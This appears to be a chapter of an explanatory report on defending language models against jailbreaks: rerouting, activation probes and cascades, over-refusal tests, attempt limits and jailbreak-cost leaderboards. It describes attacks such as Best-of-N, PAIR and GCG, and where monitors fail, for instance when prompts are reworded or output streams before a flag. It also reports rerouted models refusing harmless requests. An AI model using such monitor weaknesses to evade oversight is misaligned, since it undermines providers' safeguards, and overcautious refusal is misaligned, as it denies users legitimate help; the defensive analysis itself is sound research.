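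The trained attacker comes closest to a black-box test. It found ordinary prompts without gradients, and attackers who lack token probabilities may still be able to succeed. The search attack in the same study used the target's answers and another model's ratings of them. It succeeded 96% of the time against a model trained to resist prompt injections, but Nasr and colleagues did not try it on circuit breakers. In the study by Li and colleagues, human red-teamers with only a chat window had already broken rerouting for about half of all requests, so not every attack needs token probabilities.

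However, all these attackers learned from earlier attempts, and Best-of-N does not. The 100% result shows that every request in the test has at least one prompt that defeats circuit breakers, but not how often 160 random variations would find one.

A defense that does well against a white-box attacker can still be weak against text-based attacks. RTV detected only 58% of 50 prompts from the black-box attack PAIR. JBShield was 77% accurate on PAIR, but that figure also counts harmless prompts and came from a detector calibrated on PAIR examples. Derya and Sunar attribute the misses to PAIR's natural wording, which produces activations close to those of harmless prompts. At a 58% detection rate, an attacker who keeps rewriting a request could often get past RTV within a few attempts, unless the misses are concentrated on a small group of requests.

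## Activation monitors, false alarms and limits on attempts

Rerouting changes a model's activations so that harmful answers become incoherent. A provider can instead leave the model unchanged, read its activations while it runs and stop it when they look harmful. JBShield, which a later attack largely defeated, works partly this way. Most monitors use small classifiers called probes. A monitor also leaves a record of suspicious attempts, which the provider can use against someone who keeps trying.

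### How a probe works

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies a token's activation x by a learned vector w, adds a constant b, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a linear probe has weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = −3. An activation of (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, which the sigmoid function converts to a score of 0.88. An activation of (1, 1) gives −2 and a score of 0.12. To train the probe, a developer runs harmful and harmless texts through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until the harmful texts score high and the harmless ones low. An MLP probe replaces the single multiplication with a small neural network, which can separate harmful from harmless activations even when no straight boundary would.

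The developer then picks a threshold, such as 0.8, at which the probe would flag the first activation and pass the second. The check takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations.

Checking every token makes the threshold harder to choose. If one flagged token stops an answer, a harmless 500-token answer has 500 chances to cause a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of being flagged, the monitor would stop about 5% of such answers. Real scores are not independent, so developers need to measure false alarms on whole answers or conversations.

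### Probes and rerouting at matched false-alarm rates

Zou and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024. They trained probes on the same harmful and retain sets they used for rerouting, with activations from layer 16 of Mistral and the last layer of Llama 3. During testing, if a probe flagged even one token, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a refusal. They set the thresholds so that the models with probes refused about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted models did, roughly 3.5% on Mistral and 6.2% on Llama 3.

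| Attack | Mistral: linear probe | Mistral: MLP probe | Mistral: rerouting | Llama 3: linear probe | Llama 3: MLP probe | Llama 3: rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 16.6% | 12.5% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Manual | 7.4% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| TAP-Transfer | 27.5% | 26.2% | 17.5% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| GCG | 18.0% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
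| Embedding | 16.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Average | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Without either defense, attacks succeeded on average 80.6% of the time on Mistral and 32.6% on Llama 3, so even the linear probe stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Rerouting did better on average, although the MLP probe beat it in two of the Mistral tests. Zou and colleagues attribute much of the probes' effectiveness to checking the activations throughout the answer.

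The test was easier for the probes because the attacker didn't know about them or optimize against them. This matters less for Best-of-N, which doesn't adapt to the defense. But the comparison doesn't measure how often a probe would miss at least one harmful answer in thousands of attempts.

A provider can also combine the two defenses. Zou and colleagues observed that activations often become much larger once rerouting takes effect. If a probe detected this, the provider could end the answer and show the user a clear message instead of gibberish. It could also count the flagged attempt.

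### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes classify the user's input, not the model's answer, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because defenders of computer systems often ask for much the same things as attackers.

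Long inputs caused the most trouble. A common design averages all the token scores, which dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose ten harmful tokens each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. (These are scores before σ, so 0 corresponds to 0.5.) In an input of 20 tokens the average is 2, but in one of 1,000 tokens it is −0.94, so the probe misses the passage. Using the highest single score would catch the passage at any length, but then one odd token could cause a false alarm.

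The researchers chose a design that takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. With equal weights, the harmful passage in the example still scores 5, while a lone token scoring 5 among harmless ones gives only −0.4. Training older designs on long inputs would have given similar results but required more than ten times the resources.

Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to classify the same inputs, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The comparison uses a weighted error rate that combines missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest penalty for false alarms on unrelated harmless inputs.

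Combining a probe with a language model worked better still. In this arrangement, a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones on:

- If the score is at or below a lower threshold, the input passes.
- If it is at or above an upper threshold, the system flags the input.
- If it falls in between, the language model decides.

One cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Another, which sent 8% of inputs to Flash, had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

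This work helped Google deploy misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remain only partly solved. Because the probe reads only the input, resending the same prompt can't change its output, though altering the prompt's spelling can.

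### A monitor that follows the whole conversation

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, built for Reflection AI's large language model Beam. The probe scores every token in the user's messages and the model's work, including its reasoning and tool use. It has about 350,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of Beam's size.

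The probe compresses activations from several layers and feeds them into a small recurrent network. This network updates a running summary of the conversation at each token, so a score can reflect earlier messages without the probe having to reprocess them. In principle, this could help against attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns.

A useful monitor also has to tell a harmful request from a harmless reply. If Beam refuses, the score should fall so the refusal can go through, and rise again if Beam later starts to help. Alfano and colleagues therefore had language models divide each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and label each chunk separately. They trained the probe on more than a million labeled chunks, many from automated attacks, including PAIR and Best-of-N.

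With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in new conversations. A monitor that used another language model, Kimi K3, to read the text detected 72.7%. Part of the gap may exist because the probe's training labels came from the same procedure as the test labels. The researchers chose difficult harmless conversations to set the threshold, so ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms.

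With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the system's output speed by 0.6%, but it needed an additional processor. In a replay of attacks that Gray Swan, the company behind Cygnet, had adapted to Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the replayed attacks could not be adapted to the probe. The researchers also counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer, when a system that shows text as the model writes it could already have revealed harmful text.

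Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text. The company's interpretability team considers these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Much of the team's monitoring work aims to catch misbehavior by the model itself, such as plans it doesn't write down, so this judgment is not a measurement of how well probes stop jailbreaks.

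### Why two tests of over-refusal disagree

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more attacks but also stops more honest users. Rerouting can also stop honest users, and two tests gave very different estimates of how often.

Zou and colleagues used 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They searched the answers for refusal phrases and, for the rerouted models, also used perplexity to detect broken text. With rerouting, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 (from 11 requests to 31) and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral.

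Soon after the rerouted models came out, an outside test found a much larger increase. On the harmful-looking but harmless requests in OR-Bench, refusals rose from 4% for the original Llama 3 to 38.5% for the rerouted version. The tester then ran several models on 200 WildChat requests as well:

| Model | WildChat refusals | OR-Bench refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, rerouted | 9% | 38.5% |
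| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The increase on WildChat was close to the one Zou and colleagues reported, so the disagreement comes mainly from the choice of requests. WildChat contains whatever people ask, and few of its requests are near the boundary of what a model should refuse. The tester read the WildChat refusals and found that most of the differences between models had little to do with danger. For example, Claude declined to write about copyrighted characters, and the automated judge sometimes counted a clarifying question as a refusal.

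OR-Bench concentrates on borderline prompts, so it is a better guide to how much rerouting hurts people whose ordinary questions contain alarming words, while WildChat is closer to the effect on an average user. The rerouted model refused to help someone with Covid who asked how to get treatment "without breaking the law", apparently because of that phrase. Another researcher pointed out that it also refused harmful requests with no obvious trigger words, including some in French, so it was not just matching keywords.

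This general caution may explain part of rerouting's low attack success rate. Zou and colleagues matched rerouting and probes on WildChat, which contains few borderline requests. The two might rank differently if matched on OR-Bench.

False alarms also limit what a provider can do with a flag. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 93% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 93 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of the flags would be false. Suspending an account after one such flag would mostly punish honest users. A second check, such as the language model in a cascade, can remove many of the false flags.

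### How detection limits the number of attempts

A model by itself has no record of previous conversations, but the company that runs it can count flagged attempts on each account, slow down or suspend accounts that collect too many, and have staff review unusual patterns, such as the many near-copies of one request that Best-of-N sends.

When a model has no monitor, an attacker can fail repeatedly with almost no consequence. Counting a monitor's flags removes part of this advantage, because even a failed attempt can bring the attacker closer to suspension.

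Let d be the chance that the monitor flags an attempt, and p the chance that an attempt produces a harmful answer without a flag. If the provider suspends an account after k flags, the account lasts k/d attempts on average. The chance that the attacker succeeds before suspension is

1 − (d/(d + p))^k

Suppose p is 0.1% and the provider suspends an account after ten flags:

| Attempts the monitor flags | Average attempts per account | Chance of success before suspension | Accounts needed for 10,000 attempts |
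|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2% | 500 |
| 20% | 50 | 5% | 200 |
| 5% | 200 | 18% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 61% | 10 |

Without a limit, 10,000 attempts at this request would almost certainly produce at least one success. A monitor that flags only one attempt in five reduces the number an attacker can make to about 50 per account. An attacker who opens about 14 accounts would still have an even chance of success, so the provider also needs to make new accounts harder to get or recognize when one person controls several.

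The example assumes that every attempt has the same chances of getting past the model and of being flagged, independent of the other attempts. In practice, a disguise that gets a request past the model may also make the monitor less likely to flag that request, and attackers can concentrate on the disguises that the monitor flags least often.

The ten-flag rule also depends on a low rate of false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month would collect one flag on average and would almost never be suspended. At 1%, they would average ten flags, and more than half of such users would be suspended within the month. Security researchers and others with borderline work would reach the limit sooner. Providers can reduce the harm by letting old flags expire, slowing accounts before suspending them and checking flags more carefully before acting on them.

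Limits on attempts work best against attackers who need many. Alfano and colleagues tested two automated attackers on 100 harmful cyber objectives against Beam with fixed defenses. PAIR needed 131 queries per objective to achieve half of them, while the team's own attack agent needed 30. After 256 queries per objective, PAIR had achieved 54% and the agent 84%. A limit averaging 50 attempts per account would therefore hold back PAIR far more than the agent. However, the agent could rewind a session and sometimes alter the results of the model's tools, which ordinary users often can't do.

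### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

A provider can make attacks harder even if it can't prevent them all, and researchers can measure the difficulty. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, points out that when one model refuses attackers, they will probably try others. They may eventually give up, find a weaker model or "make enough noise for security people to catch them".

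In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert. They looked for universal jailbreaks, combinations that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

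| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is the average amount spent per universal jailbreak found. For Claude and GPT, it is a statistical lower bound, because even if none of n random combinations succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The researchers are therefore 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, would cost at least the stated amount.

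Timm and colleagues also modeled an attacker who saves attempts by testing each combination on 8 requests first, and on 95 more only if it works on at least half of those 8. Suppose 10% of combinations pass the first test, one in 50 of all combinations is universal, and each attempt costs 5 cents. Testing a combination then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average, so the attacker can expect to make 875 attempts, at a cost of about $44, to find a universal one. The full formula gives a higher estimate when the successful combinations are close copies of each other, because a search is then less likely to find one early.

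By this method, Grok cost between $102 and $206 and Gemini between $307 and $581, depending on the area. Biology was the exception, because no combination was universal there on any of the four models. For Grok in the cyber area, the announcement gives $24, while the thrifty-attacker method gives $206. The amounts depend heavily on the method, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

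These estimates include only the providers' charges for using the models, not the cost of replacing suspended accounts, which could be larger. If an account cost $10 to open and lasted 50 attempts, the 875 attempts in the example would require 18 accounts and add $180 to the $44.

The study does not show which safeguards made Claude and GPT more expensive to break, because Timm and colleagues tested finished products from the outside and each company combines training, filters and monitors differently. They recommend activation monitors as one layer among several but did not measure the monitors' effect. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, and their costs assume an attacker who already has their tools. An expert would usually pay less. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

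### Models that anyone can download

None of these limits applies to downloadable weights. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no account to lose and can make as many attempts as their hardware allows. They can also leave out the probe, which is separate from the model. Rerouting comes with the weights, but a user can still try to undo it.

The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that once someone shares a working jailbreak for such a model, others can keep using that jailbreak indefinitely.
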